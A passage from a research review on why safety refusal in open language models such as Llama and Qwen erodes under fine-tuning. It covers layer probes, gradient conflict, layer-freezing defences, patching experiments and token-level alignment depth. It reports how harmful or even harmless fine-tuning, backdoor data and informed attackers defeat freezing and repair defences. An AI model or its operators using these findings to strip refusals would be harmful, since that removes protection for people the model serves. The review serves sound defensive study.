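$$r_\ell = \frac{1 - \text{CKA}_\ell(\text{harmful prompts})}{1 - \text{CKA}_\ell(\text{harmless prompts})}$$

A ratio above 1 means the layer's representation changed more on the harmful prompts. Excluding the lowest layers, where both changes were tiny, the ratio peaked at 2.27 in the 3B model (layers 20 to 26 of 36) and at 1.50 in the 7B model (layers 15 to 19 of 28).

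In both models, the last layer changed more on harmful prompts than these layers did, as Billa's work on ordinary fine-tuning would suggest. But its ratio was only 1.02 in the 3B model and 0.77 in the 7B model, so its change was not specific to harmful prompts. This does not refute the findings of Guo and colleagues, who measured sensitivity in the weights after a much shorter kind of training.

Zhu and colleagues then trained two kinds of probe on each layer. One predicted whether a prompt was harmful, and its accuracy stayed at about 98% after fine-tuning. The other predicted whether the model would refuse a harmful prompt, and after fine-tuning it did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. The researchers conclude that the model still represents whether a prompt is harmful, but that this no longer leads it to refuse.

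The second probe had little accuracy to lose because the original models refused most of the harmful prompts, about 91% for the 3B model and 86% for the 7B model. A probe that always predicted "refuse" would be right equally often. In the 3B model, the second probe first beat this baseline at layer 18, by 92.3% to 91.7%, a difference of about two prompts. The fine-tuned models also still refused roughly three quarters or more of harmful requests, so they had not lost the ability to refuse.

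After fine-tuning, the models may also have started to decide during their reasoning whether to refuse. Zhu and colleagues probed the last token before the reply, which is too early to detect such a decision. The fine-tuned 3B model reasoned at length in 46% of its replies and the 7B model in 60%. About 40% of those replies were harmful, compared with 2% to 4% of the others.

Zhu and colleagues got better evidence about layers by changing the training. They estimated a direction in the original model that separates refusals from compliant replies, then penalized movement along it in chosen layers during reasoning training. They needed no safety examples in the training data.

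| Layers with the penalty | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful compliance | Layers with the penalty | Qwen2.5-7B, harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.0% | Original model | 13.3% |
| None | 20.3% | None | 25.3% |
| 20–26 | 18.7% | 15–19 | 11.3% |
| 20–21 | 14.3% | 15–23 | 19.3% |
| 19–32 | 10.0% | | |

Penalizing the layers with the highest ratios was enough in the 7B model but barely helped in the 3B model, because movement along the direction continued in the layers above them. Penalizing only two of the seven layers lowered harmful compliance further, but accuracy on a multiple-choice safety test fell from 69.1% to 46.0%, which suggests broader damage. The researchers used the same harmful prompts to choose layers and score the results, so the best settings may look better than they would on new prompts.

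The penalty also worked differently in the 7B and 3B models. The 7B model reasoned at length in only 18% of its replies, but those replies were as likely to be harmful as before, so the penalty reduced harm mainly by discouraging extended reasoning. The 3B model reasoned in every reply, and only 10% of its replies were harmful.

The original effect was also limited to particular models. Fine-tuning on the same reasoning dataset did not increase harmful compliance in Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B. The 14B model almost never adopted extended reasoning, which may be why it was unaffected.

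### Conflicting gradients

Other explanations concern the new data and the training procedure, whichever layers they affect. One is that learning a new task can push the weights in a direction that makes refusal less likely. If $g_{\text{new}}$ is the gradient on the new data, $g_{\text{safe}}$ the gradient of the loss on refusals, $H$ the curvature of that loss and $\eta$ the learning rate, one simple training step changes the safety loss by about:

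$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{safe}}^\top g_{\text{new}} + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_{\text{new}}^\top H\, g_{\text{new}}$$

The first term increases the loss when the two gradients point in opposing directions. The second can increase the loss even when they don't, if the step goes in a direction where the loss curves sharply upwards.

*What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) supports the first mechanism. It selects harmless examples whose gradients or internal representations resemble those of harmful examples. Fine-tuning on 100 of these weakened refusal much more than fine-tuning on 100 random examples, and about as much as fine-tuning on 100 harmful ones.

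Guo and colleagues tested the reverse by using two published ranking methods to choose the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. The table shows Llama's compliance with harmful requests after fine-tuning on these examples.

| Extra safety examples | Random 100 | Least conflict, first method | Least conflict, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
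| 10,000 | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Avoiding conflict helped in five of the six comparisons, but harmful compliance was above 52% in all of them. Conflict therefore affects how much refusal a model loses, though most of the loss remains unexplained. The rankings used gradients from before training, so they would not reflect any conflicts that developed as the weights changed.

### Similarity between safety data and later data

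In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) propose that refusal is fragile when the original safety training examples resemble the later fine-tuning data, because the new task then alters the same internal pathways.

They fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B on 52,000 chat examples mixed with 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples. They chose safety examples that were as similar as possible to the later fine-tuning data, as different as possible from it, or random. They measured similarity as the cosine between the final-layer vectors of two examples.

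Using safety data dissimilar to the later fine-tuning data had one of its largest benefits in Llama-2-13B with 5,000 safety examples. After fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, the model's harmful output was 70.0% with dissimilar safety data and 80.3% with similar data. Some of this gap existed before the later fine-tuning, when harmful output averaged 10.3% and 16.7% across the four later tasks. The 7B models started almost level with each other, and their gap after the same fine-tuning was only 3.3 points.

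The pattern was also not fully consistent. After harmful fine-tuning, the 7B model with 5,000 dissimilar safety examples did slightly worse than the one with similar examples (69.7% against 67.0%). Gaps this small need repeated runs to confirm, because Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup can produce surprisingly different safety results.

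Similarity also doesn't explain most of the collapse. When Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on harmful examples, harmful output rose within five training steps from 21.7% to 73.3% with similar safety data, and from 21.3% to 70.3% with dissimilar data.

### Training settings

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor training settings cause much of the damage. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, another set of general instructions, and counted replies without refusal phrases as unsafe. Changing settings such as the learning rate and batch size cut the unsafe share from 16.0% to 4.6%, while the score for ordinary replies rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10.

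They also added random noise to the weights. As the noise increased, refusal disappeared while the quality of ordinary replies was still declining slowly. Random noise has no systematic conflict with refusal, so this result supports the second term in the equation above, the possibility that refusal is more sensitive than other abilities to a large enough change in any direction. Qi and colleagues took a related precaution in their fine-tuning defence by raising the learning rate gradually over the first 10 steps, because even early updates can break alignment.

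Training settings may explain some of the collapse in refusals that Guo and colleagues found. They trained all the weights at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. Kim and colleagues found that unsafe replies stayed common at this rate however long training lasted. The large fall in Llama's MMLU accuracy also suggests aggressive training. But LoRA training on 5,000 examples preserved that accuracy and still removed many refusals, so general damage to the model cannot be the whole cause.

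Kim and colleagues lowered the unsafe share further, to 2.7%, by keeping a running average of the weights:

$$\theta^{\text{avg}}_t = \eta\,\theta^{\text{avg}}_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

Here $\eta$ is the weight given to the previous average, not the learning rate. They credit the method with retaining knowledge from the original model. But at $\eta = 0.25$, the original weights make up only about 0.1% of the average after five updates, so the formula as written does not explain the benefit.

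Better settings helped less with disguised requests. The share of Llama's replies to WildJailbreak that were unsafe fell only from 57.5% to 48.9% with tuned settings and to 37.3% with averaging. The comparison leaves out the unmodified model, so it is unclear how many of the remaining unsafe replies were due to fine-tuning.

Settings also can't explain why some datasets do almost no damage. After Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 15,000 or 50,000 examples from ORCA, a third instruction dataset, it gave unsafe replies to at most 0.2% of harmful requests. This result also fits poorly with the similarity explanation. ORCA resembled a safety dataset more than Dolly or Alpaca did, so by Hsiung and colleagues' account it should have done more damage, although all three similarity scores were close to zero.

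### A pull back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, attribute fragility to the small amount of safety data compared with pretraining data. They treat a language model as a compressor, since better predictions allow a shorter encoding of a text. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how poorly the model compresses the pretraining and alignment data, $D_1$ and $D_2$. If a small new dataset $D_3$ joins the mixture, their theorem gives:

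$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

$\Theta$ means "proportional to, up to constant factors". If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data changes. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, in which the weaker one stretches more.

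The theorem assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution and that the model is trained on all three datasets together. In practice, fine-tuning happens after the earlier training and usually includes none of its data, so the theorem is at best an analogy for what happens when a released model is fine-tuned.

Their first experiment tested whether undoing training is easier than continuing it. They saved three successive checkpoints during supervised fine-tuning, then trained later checkpoints on the replies of earlier ones and vice versa. Going backwards gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although on safety data the gap was sometimes tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. The two directions used different replies as targets, so the loss may have been lower because the earlier checkpoints' replies were easier to predict.

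The second experiment tested an effect called rebound. It trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but lost safety faster and ended up less safe. Safety also dropped faster at first in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarizes this by saying that "more deeply aligned" models tend to revert faster. "Deeply" here refers to distance from the pretrained model's behaviour, not layer depth or token depth.

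The experiment's second stage used unsafe data, so it does not show that harmless training pulls a model back towards pretraining. In two studies that did use harmless data, models given more safety examples were safer afterwards. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, Guo and colleagues' Llama and Qwen models complied with fewer harmful requests if they had received 10,000 extra safety examples rather than 256. In Hsiung and colleagues' 7B models, the rate of harmful output after Alpaca training was 56.3% with 1,000 random safety examples, 41.3% with 5,000 and 32.3% with the full set of about 7,800. When the later examples were harmful, the rates were 76.3%, 66.7% and 64.0%. More safety data therefore helped in that case too, which conflicts with the rebound that Ji and colleagues observed.

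## Whether the location of refusal predicts its durability

A developer who knows which layers refusal depends on might predict that refusal will survive later training if those layers stay fixed. The developer might also use that knowledge to predict which of two models will keep refusing longer. Researchers have tested the first prediction on ten models, but the second on only five that refused reliably to begin with.

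### What a successful prediction requires

Predicting how long refusal will last requires measuring its location before the fine-tuning that might weaken it. Patching a model that has already stopped refusing shows where the damage is, but any prediction about the next round of fine-tuning needs a separate test.

That test should use models that were not used to devise the measure. With only a handful of models, a researcher who tries several formulas will probably find one that ranks them correctly by luck. The models also have to differ in durability, because if they all lose all their refusals, there is no difference for the measure to predict.

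The measure also has to predict durability better than simpler measures do. For comparisons between models, these include the initial refusal rate, the training settings and the similarity between the safety data and the later data. For comparisons between layers, the simplest alternative is the number of layers frozen. Freezing 18 of 32 layers fixes more than half of the weights that fine-tuning could otherwise change, which might protect refusal wherever those layers are. A fair control freezes the same number of layers elsewhere in the model.

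Lee and colleagues also recommend testing a defence against an attacker who knows about it, reporting the range of doses over which it works, and checking for over-refusal. They recommend comparing it with an equally large intervention that ignores location, and giving the defender a way to notice when it has failed.

### The case for freezing the safety layers

The strongest evidence that the location of refusal predicts its durability comes from *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*. Its defence, safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT), freezes the safety layers and trains the rest of the model. The paper reports that SPPFT largely preserves refusal, performs about as well as full fine-tuning on the new task and uses less computation.

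Gahyun Baek's seminar slides on *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* list four kinds of fine-tuning data: ordinary data, "implicit" attacks, backdoors (hidden triggers for harmful replies) and harmful data. According to the slides, the harmful rate was much lower than after full fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues say the original tests covered only backdoor and ordinary instruction data.

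The paper also argues that safety training creates these layers, because the gap between harmful and normal questions did not appear in the pretrained versions. The researchers could not check this in Phi-3-mini, one of their four models, because it has no public pretrained version. But Lee and colleagues' probes separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well in base models as in aligned ones. The two findings are compatible if pretraining creates a small difference that a probe can detect and safety training makes it large enough to affect the average angle between prompts.

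SPPFT meets the first requirement, since the researchers located the layers before fine-tuning. But a comparison with full fine-tuning can't show whether it matters which layers are frozen or only how many. In Liu and colleagues' backdoor test, freezing the five layers predicted to matter least still gave much of the benefit.

### The depth at which refusal returns

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues tested the freezing idea against direct harmful fine-tuning. They trained six models from four families, each on 5 to 100 harmful requests paired with compliant replies, with three random seeds per setting.

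They began with unrestricted fine-tuning, then patched the original model's state into the damaged model at a single layer. Refusal returned abruptly as the patched layer got deeper. In Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on 100 examples, a patch at layer 12 brought refusal to at most 5%, while a patch at layer 15 brought it to between 77% and 91%. The transition depth is the shallowest measured layer at which a patch restores at least half as much refusal as a patch at the last layer.

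The patch's effect depended on which prompt the patched state came from. At layer 18 of Llama, a state from the same prompt restored refusal to 90–95%, compared with 47–55% for a state from a different harmful prompt and at most 7% for a state from a harmless prompt. Refusal therefore did not return merely because the patch disrupted a harmful reply.

Transition depth by itself is a poor predictor of durability, because nobody can measure it until the model has been damaged. It also depends on the number of harmful examples. In Llama, it averaged 38% of the way through the network after 5 examples and 53% after 100.

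A measurement on the undamaged models did not predict it either. Lee and colleagues found the last layer that writes the refusal direction in four of the undamaged models. That layer was above the transition depth in two and below it in the other two.

### Freezing every layer up to the transition

Lee and colleagues then froze all layers from 0 to about the transition depth and repeated the 100-example attack. As a control, they froze the same number of final layers instead. The table gives ranges over three runs on AdvBench prompts. "Unsafe" is the share of replies that Llama Guard rated unsafe.

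| Model | Frozen layers | Refusal, original | Refusal, no freeze | Refusal, freeze | Unsafe, no freeze | Unsafe, freeze | Unsafe, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 92–96% | 0% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 0–15 of 32 | 99–100% | 1–6% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
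| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 97–99% | 0–1% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 91–93% | 0% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

Freezing did not preserve explicit refusal in any model. It failed in the same way in the three-layer example, because changes to the other weights could still remove refusal when one weight was frozen.

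But freezing did make the replies less harmful, and the position of the frozen layers mattered. Unsafe replies became less common in all six models, while the control freeze had little effect in most of them. The share of replies that Llama Guard rated safe despite containing no refusal phrase rose from 7% to 30%. Two thirds of these included a legal or ethical warning. For example, one model repeated a request for a program to steal company data and added that this would be illegal and unethical. Counting only refusal phrases therefore misses some of the benefit, though most replies were still unsafe in nearly every model.

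These attacks used LoRA on the attention weights, but SPPFT applies to full fine-tuning, so Lee and colleagues repeated the Llama test with full fine-tuning. Refusal again fell to 0–1%. With the freeze, 67–85% of replies were unsafe, compared with 96–98% without it. The partly frozen model fitted the harmful examples as well as the unrestricted one did, so the upper layers had enough capacity to learn them.

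They also tested the bands published for SPPFT.

| Model | Frozen band | Refusal, original | Refusal, no freeze | Refusal, band frozen | Refusal, equal band higher up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 98–100% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 6–14 | 99–100% | 1–13% | 0–10% | 5–14% |
| Gemma-2B | 6–11 | 93–97% | 1–9% | 12–19% | 4–15% |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 | 99–100% | 1% | 1–5% | 0–3% |

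Only Gemma-2B shows a possible benefit, and in one of its three runs the control did better than the published band. Errors in locating the bands are unlikely to explain the failure, because freezing layers 0 to 17 of Llama-3.1-8B also failed. That range includes the published Llama bands plus a margin of several layers.

These results don't contradict SPPFT's success on ordinary data. They show that the success does not carry over to 100 harmful examples.

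### How the damage moved

Lee and colleagues repeated the Llama attack with different numbers of frozen layers and measured the transition depth each time.

| Frozen layers | Transition depth in three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 29, 30, at least 29 |
| 0–27 | 30, at least 30, above 30 |

Some of this movement is automatic, because frozen layers are identical to the original model's. Patching them changes nothing, so the transition has to be above them. That explains why the depth rose past 17 when layers 0 to 17 were frozen, but not why it rose to 27 or 28. Patches at layers 18, 21 and 24 restored almost no refusals, so the changes above layer 24 were enough to stop refusal even when everything below them was intact.

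The reverse test gave a consistent result. Copying the restricted attack's state into the original Llama at layers 28, 30 and 31 cut refusal from 93–95% to zero, while copying the state from a model fine-tuned on harmless data left refusal at 70–85%. As more layers were frozen, the total weight change fell to 55% of the unrestricted attack's, while the average change per trainable matrix rose to 157%.

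The transition moved much less in the other five models. It went from layer 15 to 17 in Tulu and from 19 to 22 or 23 in OLMo-2-13B. In one OLMo-2-7B run, it was at layer 18 both before and after the freeze. The boundary itself accounts for much of these smaller moves, so Llama is the only clear case of damage moving far up the network.

The models also differed when only the last layer was trainable. OLMo-2-13B still refused 90–96% of harmful requests, with no unsafe replies, and OLMo-2-7B refused 66–73%. The other four refused at most 11%. Qwen was one of those four, but only 0–3% of its replies were unsafe.

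Protecting only a narrow band of middle layers can't block every attack, because training just the first four layers reduced refusal to 32% or less in all six models. Protection would have to cover those layers and most of the upper ones, which would leave little of the model for legitimate fine-tuning.

### A fragility score weighted by depth

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SKIN-DEEP*, propose a score for comparing models before any fine-tuning. Several of them also worked on the freezing study. They run 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts of matched length through an aligned model and its base version. At each layer, they find the direction along which the aligned model's vectors vary most relative to the base model's:

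$$v_\ell = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} v^\top\left(\Sigma_\ell^{\text{aligned}} - \alpha\,\Sigma_\ell^{\text{base}}\right)v$$

The two $\Sigma$ matrices describe how the vectors vary across prompts, and $\alpha = 100$ sets the penalty for variation already present in the base model. The researchers then measure how far apart the harmful and harmless prompts lie along this direction. The measure is Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. The Geometric Fragility Score adds up the layers:

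$$\text{GFS} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\ell}{L}\,|d_\ell|\,\bigl(1 - |\cos(v_\ell, r_\ell)|\bigr)$$

Here $r_\ell$ is the refusal direction. A separation of 3 with a cosine of 0.2 adds $0.75 \times 3 \times 0.8 = 1.8$ to the score at layer 24 of 32, but 0.6 at layer 8. A high score is meant to indicate fragile refusal.

The weight $\ell/L$ is assumed rather than estimated from data on lost refusals. The weights also sum to $(L+1)/2$, which is 16.5 for a 32-layer model and 32.5 for a 64-layer one. Two models with the same profile by relative depth can therefore get very different scores.

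To test the score, the researchers fine-tuned seven models with LoRA on up to 200 harmless Alpaca examples. Before fine-tuning, five of the models complied with at most 10% of harmful prompts.

| Model | GFS before fine-tuning | Harmful compliance after 200 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 2.285 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.899 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.670 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.468 | 100% |
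| Gemma-2-9B | 1.315 | 68% (48–80% in repeated runs) |

Gemma, the model with the lowest score, was the only one that kept any refusals. The score was measured before the change, but the result is weak evidence because an unrelated score would have a one-in-five chance of ranking that model lowest. The other four all reached 100% compliance, so this test can't establish whether the score ranks them correctly. Gemma also complied fully after some smaller amounts of training, so its advantage depends on how much training is done.

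Full compliance after training on 200 harmless examples is also an unusually severe result. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the released Llama-3.1-8B complied with only 2.4% of harmful requests after LoRA training on 100 Alpaca examples. This gap suggests that training settings or scoring could affect compliance more than the differences in GFS do.

Even a larger version of this result would not show that layer depth matters. Gemma's score was low largely because its directions $v_\ell$ were closest to the refusal direction, with an average cosine of 0.33, compared with 0.10 to 0.26 in the three other models the researchers examined most closely. The researchers also tried other depth weights on a separate set of eight models. The ranking with equal weights correlated at 0.69 with the original, while rankings with weights that favoured later layers correlated at 0.86 and 0.88. These correlations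 show how much the weights affect the ranking, but not which ranking best predicts the loss of refusal.

The depth of a model's safety signal also depends on the prompt format. In Yi-1.5-9B, harmful and harmless prompts separated most in the middle layers with plain prompts, but at layer 46 of 48 with chat formatting. In Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B, the greatest separation moved from the late layers to layer 1.

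Four of the models that *SKIN-DEEP* ranked also appear in the freezing study, so they allow a rough check on a different kind of fine-tuning. The last column gives the smallest tested number of harmful examples that cut refusal to 20% or less in at least one run.

| Model | GFS | Transition depth at 100 examples | Harmful examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 2.285 | 0.47 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.899 | 0.65 | 10 |
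| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.597 | 0.53 | 5 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.962 | 0.81 | 5 |

A low GFS did not predict durable refusal in these four models. By that measure, Yi should have lasted longest and Tulu should have failed first, but the order was closer to the reverse. Transition depth didn't predict durability either, since Llama and Yi failed at the same dose despite very different depths. Four models are too few to establish that a high GFS means durable refusal, and the score may work differently for harmful and harmless data. Still, the comparison is a reason not to use GFS as a general measure of durability.

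*SKIN-DEEP* claims only an association at one dose, not a calibrated forecast for other attacks, amounts of data or training methods. To show that depth causes durability, a study would have to change the depth of safety training in one model and keep everything else the same. A test of RepNoise, a defence that removes harmful representations across layers, comes closer to this design.

The quantization results don't support a general location score any better, because the sensitivity of a model's worst single cache layer poorly predicted how many refusals the whole model lost.

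### Repairing two selected layers

Location might still help a developer decide where to repair a damaged model. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, choose two layers before fine-tuning and use them to restore refusal afterwards. To choose them, they strengthen or weaken the weights of one layer at a time by a fraction $\alpha$ and count how many harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts the model refuses. With $c_\ell^+$ and $c_\ell^-$ as the counts after strengthening and weakening layer $\ell$, the layer's score is:

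$$\kappa_\ell = \max_{\alpha \in \{0.1,\,0.2\}} \frac{c_\ell^+(\alpha) - c_\ell^-(\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

If a model refuses 60 prompts after a layer is strengthened by 10% and 45 after it is weakened by 10%, the value for that setting is $(60 - 45)/0.1 = 150$. Strengthening a layer increases refusal if its score is positive and reduces refusal if its score is negative. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most layers had scores near zero.

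After the user's fine-tuning, SLDR trains a LoRA adapter on the layers with the highest and lowest scores, using 100 harmful prompts with safe replies. For each new prompt, the system compares the prompt's internal representation with stored harmful and harmless examples. It switches the adapter on only if the prompt looks more like the harmful ones.

The main test fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to classify the sentiment of sentences, using 1,000 examples of which 0 to 20% were harmful. Without a defence, the share of unsafe replies averaged 11.54% and task accuracy was 92.39%. With SLDR, the figures were 0.08% and 92.32%. The earlier method with the lowest share of unsafe replies, 1.50%, reduced accuracy to 84.86%. Another earlier method had 1.68% unsafe replies and 91.79% accuracy, so SLDR's advantage over it was small in absolute terms.

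The damage in that test was mild, since at most 20.9% of replies were unsafe without a defence. Mistral-7B was a harder test, because with 10% harmful data, 49.4% of its replies were unsafe without a defence. With SLDR, only 0.1% were. Zhang and colleagues also report near-zero harm in Llama with up to 90% harmful data.

These results show that the complete system works in these settings, but not that the chosen layers explain its success, because the system also includes direct safety training and a detector. For all four mixtures with harmful data, task accuracy was identical to two decimal places with and without SLDR. The detector probably sent almost every task sentence to the unrepaired model, which would preserve accuracy whichever layers the repair changed. Ordinary sentiment sentences are easy to tell from harmful requests, so task accuracy is weak evidence of how the system handles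 harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues report that repairing both selected layers helps. To show that their method of choosing layers matters, they would need to train equally large additions on randomly chosen layers with the same data and detector. Another result suggests the difference might be small. When *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* started safety training from features in a single layer, the choice among three widely spaced layers changed the share of safe replies by less than one percentage point.

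SLDR also repairs damage after it happens rather than making the original refusals more durable. It works only if the provider keeps control of the model and its detector, because someone who has the weights can run the fine-tuned model without the repair.

### Accidental and deliberate change

Freezing is most promising when a few harmful examples enter the training data by mistake. After training on five harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused 91–96% of harmful requests with layers 0 to 17 frozen, 0–5% without a freeze, and 16–24% with the control freeze. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, it still refused after ten examples. After 25 examples, OLMo-2-7B refused 95–98% with the freeze and 30–50% with the control. In both models, the position of the frozen layers mattered.

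The benefit was less certain elsewhere. After 25 examples, the freeze preserved 21–52% refusal in Tulu and 33–60% in Qwen2.5-14B, where the control preserved 26–35%. In Yi, the control worked almost as well as freezing the chosen layers. The low-dose attacks on OLMo-2-13B failed even without a freeze, so the freeze had nothing to prevent.

Lee and colleagues also trained Llama on 100 examples of a legitimate task with harmful examples mixed in. When 5% of the data was harmful, the model refused 74–92% of harmful requests with the freeze and at most 10% without it. With the freeze, it still learned the task, though slightly less well. When 15% of the data was harmful, refusal with the freeze fell to 8–14%.

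In this experiment, 5% meant five harmful examples. A dataset of 10,000 examples with the same percentage would contain 500, far more than the number at which the freeze failed when all the data was harmful. The additional harmless examples might reduce the damage, but the experiment did not test that. Providers should not assume that 5% contamination is safe at every dataset size.

Knowing the location of refusal is therefore somewhat useful for preventing accidental change. A provider that controls fine-tuning can freeze the lower part of the network as an extra precaution, as long as it also tests the model at the expected dose and filters the data. A boundary that works for Llama may not work for another model.

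The location of refusal gives little protection against deliberate change. An attacker can add more harmful examples or rely on the layers that remain trainable, and anyone with open weights can train the frozen layers anyway. Repairs have a similar weakness. Lee and colleagues found a repair that restored refusal in four models after short fine-tuning runs, but ordinary changes in training weakened it in Llama, and it failed completely against an attacker who knew how it worked. A warning system flagged only 3 of the repair's 14 failures. Most of the failures it missed came from ordinary fine-tuning, so a provider could believe the repair had worked and release a model that still complies with harmful requests.

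## Training refusal to hold beyond the first words of a reply

Freezing layers did not protect the model against fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, because fine-tuning could still change the unfrozen layers. Other proposals target the model's output instead of its layers, building on Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply.

### Measuring change at each token

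Qi and colleagues compared aligned and base models using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a request $x$ and the reply's earlier tokens $y_{<k}$, the divergence at position $k$ is a sum over every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(k) = \sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

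The KL divergence between the aligned and base models is zero when both assign the same probability to every token. Suppose a reply can open only with "I", which starts a refusal, or "Sure". The aligned model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, and the base model gives them 0.30 and 0.70. The divergence is $0.98 \ln(0.98/0.30) + 0.02 \ln(0.02/0.70) \approx 1.09$. Ten tokens into a harmful answer, the aligned model might split its probability 0.55 to 0.45 between two words while the base model splits it evenly, which gives a divergence of only about 0.005.

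This comparison requires giving both models the same text, so the researchers paired each of the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI with a harmful answer from a jailbroken copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo. For Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later in the answer.

A low divergence can mean that safety training didn't change the later predictions, or that the next word was so predictable that almost any two models would agree on it. A high divergence doesn't show whether the change made the model safer, so tests of behaviour are better evidence. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful output for 42.1% of requests when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and for 57.0% when given the first 40.

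In the reverse test, which used base models, starting the reply with "I cannot" reduced Llama-2-7B's harmful output from 68.6% to 16.4%, and starting with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced it to 2.1%. Pretraining had already taught the model to continue a refusal, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by making the model start one.

Even a bare "I apologize" cut harmful output to 14.4% in this base model. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with an opening apology, so those refusals are weak evidence that refusal training survived fine-tuning.

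### Why later tokens change less

Qi and colleagues attribute the problem to the training examples. People who write model replies don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In RLHF, the model is scored on its own replies, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that training could penalize. The probability of a whole harmful reply is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Training can bring this product to zero by lowering only the first probability, even if the second stays at 1.

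*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* gives a mathematical explanation. It assumes that after some position $t_c$, the base model is nearly certain of each next token in both refusals and harmful replies:

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

A model learns little from a token it already expects. In supervised training, the gradient on the correct token's score has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. It is 0.95 for a token with probability 0.05, but 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99. If $C$ limits how strongly the weights can affect the scores, the gradient of the later predictions satisfies:

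$$\|\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t})\| < C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

The researchers use this to prove that a fixed number of gradient steps, with either supervised fine-tuning or DPO, leaves the later predictions close to the base model's. The proof assumes that training succeeds on the early tokens, that gradients and curvature are bounded, and that the learning rate shrinks as the number of steps grows, which limits how far the weights can move in total.

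The assumption of near-certainty doesn't hold in practice. On 256 harmful requests with paired replies, two base Llama models gave the actual next token an average probability of about 0.5 after the opening. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the bound is $C$, which holds for any prediction. The researchers describe the measurements as support for a softer version of their assumption. The measurements are consistent with later tokens providing a weaker training signal, but the theorem does not establish this for these models.

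Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, attribute the pattern to token position. They argue that later tokens depend on longer contexts, which dilute the gradient, while early tokens influence everything that follows. The argument is not a formal proof, and it has a gap because the same weights process every position, so a strong gradient from an early token can change later predictions too.

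In Llama-3.1-8B, the aligned model's KL divergence from the base model fell from about 1.8 at the start of a reply to about 0.5 later on. The researchers also counted "base-favoured" tokens, which the base model rates as more likely than the aligned model does, and interpreted them as signs of incomplete safety training. But probabilities must add up to 1, so the base model will favour some tokens whenever the two models' predictions differ. Most of the tokens they counted were punctuation, formatting and common words.

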